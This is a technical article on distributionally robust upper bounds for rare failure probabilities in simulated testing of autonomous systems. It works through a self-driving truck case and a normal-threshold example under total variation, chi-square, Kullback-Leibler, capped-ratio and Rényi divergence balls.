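# Distributionally robust bounds on rare failure probabilities under uncertain disturbance models

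## Failure probabilities and the disturbance models they assume

A distributionally robust bound on a failure probability is an upper limit that holds for every probability model in a chosen set. Such bounds matter most for systems that seldom fail, such as driving software or aircraft controllers. Engineers test these systems largely in simulation, and the simulated failure rate depends on the random inputs chosen for the simulator.

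### From a simulator to a probability

The program under test, called the agent, receives observations and chooses actions. It could be a truck's route planner or a trained neural network that flies a drone. Testing does not change the agent. A disturbance is a random input that the agent does not control, such as sensor noise, a gust of wind or another driver's decision to brake. A rollout is one simulated episode in which the agent runs under a sequence of disturbances, usually one per time step. If the disturbances include every source of randomness, the sequence determines whether the agent fails. The failure set F is the set of all sequences that make the agent fail.

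To speak of a probability one also needs a distribution over the sequences. The nominal model P is the distribution that the simulator uses, and the nominal failure probability is the weight that P puts on the failure set:

p = P(F)

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) score each rollout and call it a failure when the score passes a threshold. The plain Monte Carlo estimate of the failure probability p is the share of rollouts that fail. When p is near one in a billion, this estimate may take billions of rollouts.

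F depends only on the agent and the simulator, so anyone can check whether a given sequence belongs to it by running the sequence. P is an assumption about the outside world and, according to Delecki and colleagues, typically comes from real-world data or expert knowledge. Changing P changes p, even though the agent behaves exactly as before.

This dependence is severe for rare failures because F usually lies in the tail of P, where data are thinnest. A thousand measurements of a sensor determine its typical error quite well but hardly constrain the error that occurs once in a million readings, so the estimate of that error depends on the shape of the fitted curve. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) isolates this effect by assuming that computing error is negligible, and identifies missing knowledge of the tail as the main threat to the estimate. The effect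 is much larger for heavy-tailed inputs, whose tail probabilities fall as a power law, than for light-tailed inputs, whose tail probabilities fall exponentially or faster.

### A trucking planner under assumed noise

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the main scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. At every time step, the simulator adds an error to that vehicle's position as the truck perceives it. A rollout is a failure if the two collide.

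The errors follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Its standard deviation is 0.02x + 1 along the road and 0.00625y + 0.2 across it, where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle in each direction. If the unit is metres, the error along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead has a standard deviation of 2 metres. Warner and colleagues set this distribution as a requirement for the sensor and treated it as an upper bound on the error. They did not measure it, because real sensor noise is skewed, expensive to characterise and specific to the hardware. They argue that a sensor that meets the requirement errs no more than the model does, so the truck should be at least as safe with that sensor as in the simulation.

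Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, with noise drawn straight from this model, produced no collision in 2,000 rollouts, which took about 26 hours. Two guided searches did find collisions:

- Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary chooses the noise, and it earns more reward when the noise is more probable under the nominal model. After training, 94.6 percent of 300 rollouts ended in a collision.
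- Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model over and over on the noise sequences that brought the vehicles closest together. It gave nine collisions in 300 rollouts. Four were unavoidable, since the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can, and the study classes the other five as failures of the planner.

Both searches draw noise from their own distributions, which make collisions more likely, and the study does not convert its counts back into a probability under the Gaussian model, so neither percentage estimates p. The study does show that the failure set contains sequences that 2,000 ordinary rollouts missed.

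The upper-bound argument is open to doubt. It holds if smaller errors always make collisions less likely, but the collisions also depended on the direction of the errors. A cut-in collision required a leftward bias in the noise. The nominal model scores each time step separately around a mean of zero, so it assigns an extremely low probability to a long run of errors to the same side. A slightly miscalibrated sensor, with a constant offset and correspondingly less scatter, could satisfy a limit on the size of its errors and still routinely produce such runs. Warner and colleagues concede that the accuracy of the noise model limits how far their failure patterns generalise, and they do not examine the gap between simulation and reality.

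### One normal disturbance and a threshold

The trucking study cannot show how wrong p is, because nobody knows the true noise. An example small enough to solve exactly can. Take a single disturbance X. Nominally it is standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent fails whenever X exceeds 4.753. Then

p = P(X > 4.753) = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that the true mean is 0.1 and everything else is right. The true failure probability is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 4.653, which is about 1.6 in a million.

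An error of a tenth of a standard deviation in the mean is easy to make, because a shift of that size amounts to two standard errors of the sample mean only after 400 independent measurements. Yet it raises the failure rate by more than 60 percent. An error in the standard deviation can raise it further. If the mean is 0 but the standard deviation is 1.1, the agent fails nearly eight times in a million.

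### What a confidence interval leaves out

More rollouts do not correct this error. As their number grows, the Monte Carlo estimate converges to one in a million and its confidence interval narrows around that figure, excluding the true value of 1.6 in a million. The interval covers only sampling error, which comes from the simulator's random choice of sequences. Likewise, zero failures in 2,000 rollouts of the truck gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 0.15 percent on p, but that limit is conditional on the Gaussian noise.

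Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins*, split the variance of a simulated average into two parts, one from simulation noise and one from estimating the simulator's components from data. The textbook confidence interval accounts for only the first, so it may miss the true value more often than its stated confidence implies. Estimating the components can also bias the average, and the variance does not measure that bias.

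Simulation researchers call the part of the uncertainty that comes from the input distributions "input uncertainty", and they have built wider intervals to include it. *Quantifying Distributional Input Uncertainty via Inflated Kolmogorov-Smirnov Confidence Band* (2024) does this for the whole distribution of a simulator's output. Such methods start from a sample of real disturbances, which the trucking study did not have.

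Another response is Bayesian model averaging, in which the analyst starts from a prior distribution over the unknown parameters, updates it with data, draws many plausible models from the result and runs the simulator under each. Ghasemloo and colleagues keep the spread of the answers and report an interval. Collapsing them into one averaged failure probability is riskier. Suppose that in the normal example the analyst's uncertainty about the mean is itself normal, centred on 0 with standard deviation 0.1. The averaged failure probability is then about 1.1 in a million. This fairly summarises the analyst's beliefs, but it is well below the 1.6 in a million that results from a mean of 0.1, which is only one standard deviation from 0. The average also depends on the prior, and it includes only the kinds of error that the analyst has represented with a parameter.

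Structural engineers also have to estimate very small failure probabilities, and they often treat lack of knowledge separately from natural variability. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (2017) does this with probability boxes, which set upper and lower limits on a distribution function. It produces a range of failure probabilities without weighting the distributions within those limits.

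### A set of models in place of one

A distributionally robust bound follows the same logic with a different kind of set. Choose a measure D of how far a model Q lies from the nominal model P, and choose a radius r. The ambiguity set contains every disturbance model within that radius:

U(r) = { Q : D(Q, P) ≤ r }

The worst-case failure probability is the highest probability that any of these models gives to the failure set:

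q = sup { Q(F) : Q in U(r) }

Here "sup" means the maximum or, if no model attains one, the value that the probabilities approach from below. The ratio q/p is the inflation factor. It equals 1 at radius zero, where the set contains only P, and never decreases as the radius grows.

If the ambiguity set contains the true disturbance model, a property called coverage, then the true failure probability is at most q. This guarantee needs no prior weights, and the true model need not be normal or belong to any other family. However, the set includes every distribution within the radius r, even shapes that no engineer would expect from a real sensor, and the worst of them determines q. The guarantee also depends on r, which Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, say "has to be chosen by hand", though data can guide the choice in some settings.

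The older kind of ambiguity set fixes or limits a few moments, typically the mean and the variance, and includes every distribution that agrees with them. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that very different distributions can share the same moments, so the set always includes implausible ones that ample data would rule out. A ball around a nominal model P, by contrast, can shrink towards P as knowledge improves. Moment bounds can also rise quickly. In one test case of *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026), letting the moments vary slightly raised the upper bound on the probability of an unsafe outcome to about 0.91.

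The approach has several origins. Kuhn and colleagues credit Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Robust optimization, from the 1970s on, dropped probabilities and guarded against the worst parameter value in a set. Robust control did something similar for machines whose dynamics are known only roughly, and the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent applied its methods to economic policy.

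Researchers in finance arrived at the same construction while studying model risk, the losses that follow from trusting a wrong model. Breuer and Csiszár take the worst expected loss over a ball around a best-guess distribution, and intend the ball to cover both estimation errors and a wrong choice of distribution family. Glasserman and Xu (2014), in *Robust risk measurement and model risk*, likewise start from a baseline model and look for the worst error that a limited deviation from it can cause. Researchers in rare-event simulation took up the idea late. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, observe that the field's standard techniques require the distribution to be specified exactly. Their set-up, a ball around a standard normal model and a failure set far from its centre, is close to the threshold example above.

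### Measuring the difference between two models

Most work on such balls uses one of two families of measures, which define closeness between models differently.

An f-divergence compares probabilities outcome by outcome. Its raw material is the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more probable the outcome x is under the alternative model than under the nominal one. A convex function f, with f(1) = 0, turns each ratio into a penalty, and the divergence is the average penalty under the nominal model:

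D(Q‖P) = Σ P(x) f( Q(x)/P(x) )

For continuous disturbances, an integral over densities replaces the sum. The choice f(s) = s log s gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, f(s) = (s − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, and f(s) = ½|s − 1| gives the total variation distance. Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any event.

The Wasserstein distance looks at how far apart the outcomes themselves are. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. The distance is the least cost of reshaping one pile into the other, where moving a grain costs its mass times the distance it travels:

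W(Q, P) = inf E[ d(X, Y) ]

Here X follows Q, Y follows P, d is the distance between outcomes, and the infimum is over all ways of pairing X with Y. This is the order-1 version. The order-2 version averages squared distances and then takes the square root.

A disturbance with two outcomes shows how f-divergences differ from the Wasserstein distance. The wind is either 0 metres per second or a gust of 10. The gust has a probability of 1 percent in the nominal model and 2 percent in the alternative. The likelihood ratio is 2 for the gust and about 0.99 for calm air, which gives a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.0039. Turning one model into the other requires moving 1 percent of the probability mass by 10 metres per second, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 metres per second. If the gust were 20 metres per second, the Wasserstein distance would double but every f-divergence would stay the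 same.

If the nominal model gives the gust zero probability and the alternative gives it 1 percent, the likelihood ratio is infinite, and so are the Kullback-Leibler and chi-square divergences. A ball in either divergence therefore excludes every model that gives any probability to an event with zero probability under the nominal model. Breuer and Csiszár raise this as an objection to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which they call relative entropy, but they do not think it is a serious obstacle in practice. Total variation and Wasserstein distance stay finite in this case.

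| Measure | Gust probability from 1% to 2% | Gust probability from 0 to 1% | Normal mean from 0 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.0039 | infinite | 0.0050 |
| Chi-square | 0.0101 | infinite | 0.0101 |
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 |

The last column covers the threshold example, whose true model is at a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.005 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from the nominal model. A ball of either radius, in its own measure, contains the true model, so its q is at least 1.6 in a million. The other models in the ball determine how far q exceeds that figure.

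## Worst-case probability over an f-divergence ball

The worst-case failure probability over an f-divergence ball can be found by solving one equation with one unknown, even though the ball contains infinitely many disturbance models. Failure either occurs or doesn't, so a model matters only through the probability it gives to the failure set F. Among the models that give F a certain probability, the closest to the nominal model P multiplies P by one constant inside F and another outside it.

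### Reduction to two outcomes

Assume that the nominal failure probability p lies strictly between 0 and 1. Take any model Q in the ball, and let q be the probability that Q gives to F. The likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) may differ from one failing sequence to the next. Build another model, Q*, by averaging this ratio under P, separately over the failing sequences and over the rest. Since the failing sequences have total probability p under P and q under Q, Q* multiplies the nominal probability of every failing sequence by q/p and that of every other sequence by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The probabilities under Q* add up to 1, and Q* gives F the same probability q as Q does.

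Jensen's inequality shows that Q* is at least as close to P as Q is. For a convex function f, the average of f over several ratios is at least the value of f at their average. Applying this inside F and outside F gives

D(Q‖P) ≥ p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = D(Q*‖P)

So whenever Q lies in the ball, Q* does too, and the search for the worst case can ignore every model that does not have the two-constant form. What remains is a problem in the single number q:

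maximise q subject to p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ r

The left-hand side of the constraint is the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with failure probabilities q and p. It is zero at q = p and never decreases as q rises from there, so the worst-case failure probability is the largest q ≤ 1 that satisfies the constraint. A model in the ball attains this value, so no smaller bound holds for the whole ball.

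In the threshold example, the averaging reduces the divergence by a factor of about 30,000. The true model has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.005 from P, while the two-constant model with the same failure probability, 1.6 in a million, has a divergence of about 0.00000017. Nearly all of the true model's divergence comes from shifting ordinary disturbances that never cause a failure. A ball large enough to contain the true model therefore also contains models in which the same total divergence comes from F, and these models fail far more often.

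This result has several proofs in the literature. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, use Lagrange multipliers to bound the probability that a loss exceeds a high level. At the optimum, the derivative of f at the likelihood ratio is a linear function of the event's indicator, so the ratio takes one value when the event happens and another when it does not. Their proof requires f to be differentiable and strictly convex, which excludes total variation, but Jensen's inequality covers that case. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, derive the same two constants for the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the related Rényi divergences.

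Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, start from the data-processing inequality, which states that discarding information never increases an f-divergence. Reducing each rollout to one bit, failure or no failure, discards information, so if two disturbance models are within f-divergence r of each other, their distributions over that bit are too.

### Equal nominal probabilities give equal bounds

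The agent, the simulator and the number of disturbances in a rollout affect the constraint only through p. One can compute q from p and r on a pocket calculator, without running the simulator again or searching over models. Since q never falls as p rises, an upper bound on p gives an upper bound on q.

The calculation can be done without a simulator. Birghila and colleagues apply it to 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims. They fit a heavy-tailed curve to the largest claims, read off the probability p of exceeding each level, and solve the two-outcome equation at that level. With f(s) = (s^2.86 − 1)/1.86 and a radius of 0.01, the worst-case tail lies slightly outside the 95 percent confidence intervals of the fitted curve.

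The drawback is that the bound is the same for a fragile agent and a sturdy one with equal nominal failure probabilities, because an f-divergence does not account for how close outcomes are to each other. Compare the agent that fails when X exceeds 4.753 with a hypothetical one that fails only when X is within 0.00000125 of zero. Both have a nominal failure probability of one in a million, so any given f-divergence ball gives them the same q. Yet moving the mean of X to 0.1 raises the first agent's failure rate by more than 60 percent and lowers the second's by half a percent.

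Researchers in optimization mostly use the reduction in reverse. They start with a limit on the failure probability, called a chance constraint, and look for a design that meets it under every model in the ball. Kuhn and colleagues credit Hu, Hong and So (2013) and Jiang and Guan (2016) with showing that this is equivalent to meeting a stricter limit under the nominal model alone. According to *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020), the robust problem is almost as easy as the ordinary one, because the only extra work is calculating the stricter limit.

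### Total variation and chi-square

For total variation, f(s) = ½|s − 1|, and each of the two terms in the constraint equals (q − p)/2. Hence

q = p + r

or q = 1 if the sum exceeds 1. The radius is simply added to the nominal failure probability, however small that is. Kuhn and colleagues relate this ball to Huber's contamination model from robust statistics, in which a fraction r of the observations comes from an arbitrary distribution. In a simulation study, this amounts to allowing that in a fraction r of all episodes the disturbances could be anything, including sequences chosen to make the agent fail.

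The scaling of the distance can differ between papers, which changes the formulas. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) and *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* both use f(s) = |s − 1|, without the factor of one half, which doubles every distance. The worst case in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* is therefore p + r/2.

For the chi-square divergence, f(s) = (s − 1)², and the constraint becomes

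(q − p)²/p + (q − p)²/(1 − p) = (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)) ≤ r

which gives

q = p + √(r p(1 − p))

again with a ceiling of 1. The quantity √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of the failure indicator under P, so the bound lies √r standard deviations above p. The formula also follows from a general property that Kuhn and colleagues prove: the chi-square divergence is the largest value, over all bounded functions of the disturbance, of the squared change in the function's mean divided by its nominal variance. Taking the failure indicator as the function yields the bound. Cauchois and colleagues print the corresponding formula with a factor of 2 under the root. That factor belongs to f(s) = ½(s − 1)², which they define earlier, and not to the (s − 1)² printed beside the formula.

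### Kullback-Leibler: a root search and its dual

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst case solves

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r

with natural logarithms. If r is at least log(1/p), which is 13.8 for p of one in a million, the ball contains a model that always fails and q is 1. For smaller radii the equation has no solution in elementary functions, but its left-hand side increases with q above p, so repeated halving of an interval finds the root. With p at one in a million, the left-hand side is 0.00455 at q = 0.0008 and 0.00591 at q = 0.001. The root for r = 0.005 must lie between them, and a few more halvings give 0.00087.

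A dual formula reaches the same value from above. Kuhn and colleagues present a classical identity, due to Donsker and Varadhan, that writes the Kullback-Leibler divergence as a maximum over functions of the disturbance. Choosing the function that equals t on F and 0 elsewhere shows that every model Q satisfies

D(Q‖P) ≥ t q − log(1 − p + p eᵗ)

If Q lies in the ball, then D(Q‖P) is at most r, and so

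q ≤ ( r + log(1 − p + p eᵗ) ) / t for every t > 0

The minimum of the right-hand side over t equals the worst-case probability. At the minimising t, the worst model's likelihood ratio is eᵗ times as large inside F as outside.

Every positive t in the dual gives a valid bound, so stopping the search over t early loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. In the threshold example, t = 5 gives 0.00103, t = 8 gives 0.00100, and the best value, t = 6.77, gives 0.00087. If r is larger than p, setting t = log(r/p) avoids the search and gives the explicit bound q ≤ 2r/log(r/p), which is 0.0012 here.

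The same minimum appears in finance as the entropic value-at-risk, a risk measure that Amir Ahmadi-Javid built from Chernoff's inequality for tail probabilities. For a random loss X and a confidence level 1 − α, it is

EVaR(X) = inf over t > 0 of (1/t) log( E[exp(tX)]/α )

where E is the average under P. Let X be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let α = exp(−r). The average of exp(tX) is then 1 − p + p eᵗ, and the formula becomes the dual bound above. For any bounded loss, the highest expected loss over a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius r is the entropic value-at-risk at confidence 1 − exp(−r). A radius of 0.005 corresponds to a confidence level of only 0.5 percent, while the 99 percent level familiar from finance corresponds to a radius of 4.6.

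### A cap on the likelihood ratio

One can also limit the likelihood ratio directly, by requiring that no outcome is more than c times as probable under Q as under P. This too is an f-divergence ball. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) obtains it from a function f that is 0 for ratios between 0 and the cap and infinite above it. The two-outcome constraint reduces to q/p ≤ c, and therefore

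q = cp

or 1 if cp exceeds 1. The inflation factor is c for every agent whose failures are rare enough.

For a general loss, a greedy procedure finds the worst model. Starting with the worst outcomes, it multiplies each outcome's probability by c until the total reaches 1, then gives the remaining outcomes zero probability. The expected loss under this model is the average over the worst 1/c of outcomes, which is the conditional value-at-risk at confidence 1 − 1/c. With c = 2, it is the average over the worse half of outcomes. If the loss is 1 for failure and 0 for success, all the failures fall into that half and are twice as frequent there as overall, so the expected loss is 2p.

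Conditional value-at-risk never exceeds the entropic version at the same confidence level. Conditional value-at-risk caps the likelihood ratio at exp(r). The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio under Q, so under the cap it is at most r. The Kullback-Leibler ball therefore contains every model that the cap allows, and usually many more. At a confidence level of 0.5 percent, the cap is 1.005, and the conditional value-at-risk of a failure in the threshold example is 1.005 in a million, compared with about 870 in a million for the entropic version.

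Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, argue for the cap in control engineering, where the permitted risk is usually low. They took 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2, and found the smallest ball of each type that contains all 25. They then calculated how low the nominal failure probability must be to keep the worst case below 1 percent. It must be about 0.49 percent under the cap, which had to be 2.05, and about 0.03 percent for the chi-square ball. The smallest total variation ball has a radius of 0.24, so the worst case exceeds 1 percent even if the nominal probability is zero. They report zero for Kullback-Leibler as well, but at their radius of 0.19 the two-outcome equation gives about 2 in 100 billion.

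Heinlein and colleagues also designed a controller from 1,000 disturbances drawn evenly from a square, then tested it with disturbances drawn only from the four corners. The corners make up a quarter of the area, so the cap is 4. Over 800 repetitions, the bound on the average violation probability was only slightly above the simulated value. A close match was to be expected because they had chosen the corners as an estimated worst case.

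The weakness of the cap is that a finite c may not exist. In the threshold example, the likelihood ratio between the true and the nominal model is

Q(x)/P(x) = exp(0.1x − 0.005)

which grows without limit as x increases. It exceeds 2 only beyond x = 6.98, a region to which the nominal model gives a probability of about 1.5 in a trillion, but that is enough to put the true model outside every capped ball. Two normal distributions with the same spread and different means always have this problem.

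Heinlein and colleagues give the remedy: choose a nominal distribution that is wider than any model it has to cover. For single normal disturbances with nominal mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and true values m and s, the required cap is

c = (s₀/s) exp( (m₀ − m)² / (2(s₀² − s²)) ) for s₀ > s

If the engineer widens the nominal standard deviation from 1 to 1.1 and keeps the mean at 0, the formula gives c = 1.13 for the true model. The nominal failure probability rises to 7.8 in a million and the worst case to 8.8 in a million, which is about five times the true value. This result is good, but it depends on knowing that the true tail is no heavier than the widened one, which can seldom be established from data.

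### The threshold example under each measure

For a fair comparison, each radius equals the exact divergence of the true model, which has mean 0.1, from the nominal model. Each ball is therefore just large enough to contain the true model.

| Measure | Radius | Worst-case probability q | Inflation factor q/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0399 | 0.0399 | 39,900 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.0050 | 0.00087 | 867 |
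| Chi-square | 0.01005 | 0.00010 | 101 |
| Capped likelihood ratio | no finite cap | none | none |
| True model, for comparison | | 0.0000016 | 1.6 |

All three finite bounds are correct and all are very loose, ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25.

They differ because some divergences rise more steeply than others with the likelihood ratio inside F. A model that makes failures 100 times as probable as P does, so that q is 1 in 10,000, has a total variation distance from P of about 0.0001, a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.00036 and a chi-square divergence of about 0.0098. The chi-square divergence is nearly as large as its radius in the table, whereas the other two are small fractions of theirs. Rényi divergences of order above 2 restrict large ratios more strongly than chi-square does, and the cap is their limit as the order goes to infinity.

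The worst model in the Kullback-Leibler ball follows the standard normal curve, lowered by less than a tenth of a percent, up to the failure threshold at x = 4.753. There its density jumps by a factor of almost 870, to the normal curve's height at about x = 3.0. A physical sensor is unlikely to have an error distribution with a step exactly where the agent begins to fail. The chi-square ball excludes this model, whose chi-square divergence from P is about 0.75, or 75 times the ball's radius, but it still contains a similar model whose density jumps by a factor of about 100.

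### Disturbances that the nominal model rules out

As the gust example showed, Kullback-Leibler and chi-square balls contain only models that are absolutely continuous with respect to the nominal model P, meaning that they give zero probability to any event P rules out. If p = 0, both balls therefore give q = 0 at every radius, and so does the cap. Kuhn and colleagues state more generally that an f-divergence ball contains only absolutely continuous models if f(s)/s grows without limit as s increases.

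This is a serious problem for testing, because simulators give zero probability to many events that nobody has decided are impossible. For example, a simulator that only adds noise to the positions of detected vehicles gives zero probability to a missed detection. If the agent fails only when its sensor misses a vehicle, then p is 0, and so is the worst-case probability for a Kullback-Leibler ball of any size. Adding missed detections to the nominal model makes the worst-case probability positive, even if their nominal probability is very small. If they have a nominal probability of one in a billion and always cause a failure, a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.005 already gives q = 0.00042. The bound therefore depends much more on whether the designers thought of the event than on how probable they considered it.

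For total variation, the worst-case probability q of an event with nominal probability p = 0 depends on how the ball is defined. Because f grows only linearly in s, moving probability onto such an event adds only a finite amount to the divergence, so the full ball contains models that do this and gives q = r. Kuhn and colleagues point out that most of the literature instead uses a restricted ball, which admits only models that are absolutely continuous with respect to the nominal one. The restricted ball gives q = 0 when p = 0, although both balls give q = p + r for any positive p. An analyst who wants protection against unmodelled disturbances therefore needs to check which definition a software package or theorem uses.

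Reversing the arguments of a divergence also allows the ball to include models that give positive probability to events with zero probability under P. When p is 0, the ball of all Q with D(P‖Q) ≤ r, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, gives a worst-case probability of q = 1 − exp(−r), but it excludes any model that gives zero probability to an event with positive probability under P. The reversed chi-square ball gives r/(1 + r). In the threshold example, the mean shift has the same divergence in both directions, so the radii stay at 0.005 and 0.01005, but the worst-case probabilities rise to 0.0050 for Kullback-Leibler and 0.0100 for chi-square. Both are well above the values in the table because the reversed balls include models with failures that the nominal model never produces.

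## Limiting large likelihood ratios with Rényi divergences

A Kullback-Leibler limit is weak for rare failures because it restricts only an average. The divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the alternative model Q, and an event that is still improbable under Q hardly affects this average, even if its ratio is large. In the threshold example, the worst model that the limit allows makes failures 867 times as probable, but the logarithm of 867 is only 6.8, and failures remain so rare that they add only 0.0059 to the divergence. All other outcomes become slightly less probable, which subtracts 0.0009 and brings the divergence to the permitted 0.005.

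Averaging a high power of the likelihood ratio under the nominal model identifies such models. In the example, the average of the tenth power is 1.57 for the true model, whose mean is 0.1, and exceeds 10²³ for the worst Kullback-Leibler model.

### The bound from Hölder's inequality

Write w(x) for the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) and E for an average under the nominal model. The Rényi divergence of order a, for any a above 1, is

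D_a(Q‖P) = (1/(a − 1)) log E[wᵃ]

The Rényi divergence never decreases as its order a rises. It approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence as a falls to 1, provided the Rényi divergence is finite for some a > 1, and it approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio as a goes to infinity. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence.

The failure probability under Q is the nominal average of the likelihood ratio over failures only:

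Q(F) = E[w · 1_F]

where 1_F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product of two quantities. Raise one quantity to the power a and the other to the power a/(a − 1), average each, undo the powers and multiply the results. The average of the product is at most this large. Any power of 1_F is 1_F itself, with average p, so

Q(F) ≤ (E[wᵃ])^(1/a) · p^((a−1)/a)

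By the definition of the divergence, E[wᵃ] is exp((a − 1)D_a). Taking logarithms gives the Rényi bound:

log Q(F) ≤ ((a − 1)/a) · ( D_a(Q‖P) − log(1/p) ) for every a > 1

If every model in an ambiguity set has D_a ≤ r, replacing D_a with r in the same inequality gives a bound on the worst-case failure probability q. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) contains this short proof, and the inequality is also a standard tool in data privacy research.

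The order a affects both the exponent (a − 1)/a and the divergence D_a. When a is near 1, the exponent is close to zero, so even a tiny p gives a bound close to 1. At high orders the exponent approaches 1, but D_a may be large. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) calls this dependence on the order the bound's most salient feature, and several of its proofs involve searching for the best a. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) show in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* that some order gives a bound below 1 only if the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P is less than log(1/p). Letting a go to infinity recovers the cap on the likelihood ratio, which they regard as a much cruder bound than the optimised one.

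The scaling of the divergence differs between papers. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, and Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, use R_a = D_a/a. In their scaling the bound reads

log Q(F) ≤ (a − 1)R_a − ((a − 1)/a) log(1/p)

### The threshold example at every order

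When the true model shifts the mean of a standard normal disturbance by m, the likelihood ratio is exp(mx − m²/2). The nominal average of its a-th power is exp(a(a − 1)m²/2), so

D_a = a m²/2

or 0.005a for a shift of 0.1. Inserting this into the Rényi bound gives a right-hand side that is smallest at a = √(2 log(1/p))/m, provided that this value exceeds 1. The minimum is

q ≤ exp( −( √log(1/p) − m/√2 )² )

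When p is one in a million, the best order is about 53 and gives a bound of 1.68 in a million. The true failure probability is 1.63 in a million, so the bound is only 3 percent too high.

The bound can fail if the divergence and the formula use different scalings. In the convention of Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, the divergence of the shifted model is R_a = 0.005 at every order. Using this value in the formula for D_a at order 53 gives 1.30 in a million, which is below the true value and therefore not an upper bound.

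The next table shows what happens if the ambiguity set limits only one order. Each limit equals the divergence of the true model at that order. The exact worst case comes from the two-outcome argument, which applies because the Rényi divergence of a single order is an increasing function of an f-divergence. Blanchet and Murthy give the equation to solve:

p (q/p)ᵃ + (1 − p) ((1 − q)/(1 − p))ᵃ = exp((a − 1)r)

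| Order a | Limit on D_a | Hölder bound on q/p | Exact worst case q/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 1,005 | 101 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 16.2 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 4.16 | 3.76 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 2.19 | 2.18 |
| 53 | 0.265 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

At order 2 the Hölder bound is ten times too high. Nearly all of the average of w² comes from ordinary rollouts, where the ratio is close to 1, but Hölder's inequality allows for all of it to come from failures. Solving the exact equation is worthwhile at low orders but makes almost no difference from order 20 upwards.

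The divergence never decreases with a, so a limit on one order also limits every lower order, but it limits higher orders much less tightly. The worst model under the order-2 limit makes failures 101 times as probable, and its divergence at order 53 is 4.4, about 17 times that of the true model. An engineer who limits a single order therefore needs to choose it carefully, and the best choice depends on p. For the same shift in the mean, the best order is 37 when p is one in a thousand and 74 when p is one in a trillion.

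A set that requires D_a ≤ a m²/2 at all orders avoids this choice. Averaging the likelihood ratio separately inside and outside the failure set, as in the two-outcome reduction, lowers the divergence at every order. The exact worst case over the set is therefore the smallest of the single-order values, which is again 1.68 in a million. The set contains every model, normal or not, whose likelihood ratio has moments no larger than those of the shifted normal. But like every f-divergence bound, this one depends on the agent only through p.

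Dupuis and colleagues also derive a version for small changes in a parameter. They bound the derivative of log p, which is the relative change in the failure probability per unit change in the parameter. For the mean in the threshold example, the bound is √(2 log(1/p)), or 5.26, and the true derivative is 4.95. The classical Cramér-Rao argument, which uses only the variance of the score (the derivative of the log density), gives a bound of 1,000.

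### Bounds over a family of disturbance processes

Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis obtained the event bound from a more general identity. For any bounded function g of the disturbances and any a above 1,

(1/a) log E[exp(a g)] = sup over Q of { (1/(a − 1)) log E_Q[exp((a − 1)g)] − D_a(Q‖P)/a }

where E_Q is an average under Q. As a falls to 1, this becomes the dual of the Donsker-Varadhan formula behind the Kullback-Leibler bound. Setting g to 0 on the failure set and to −M elsewhere, then letting M grow, turns the identity into the Rényi bound. Other choices of g bound the average of an exponential cost, such as one that penalises long queues steeply.

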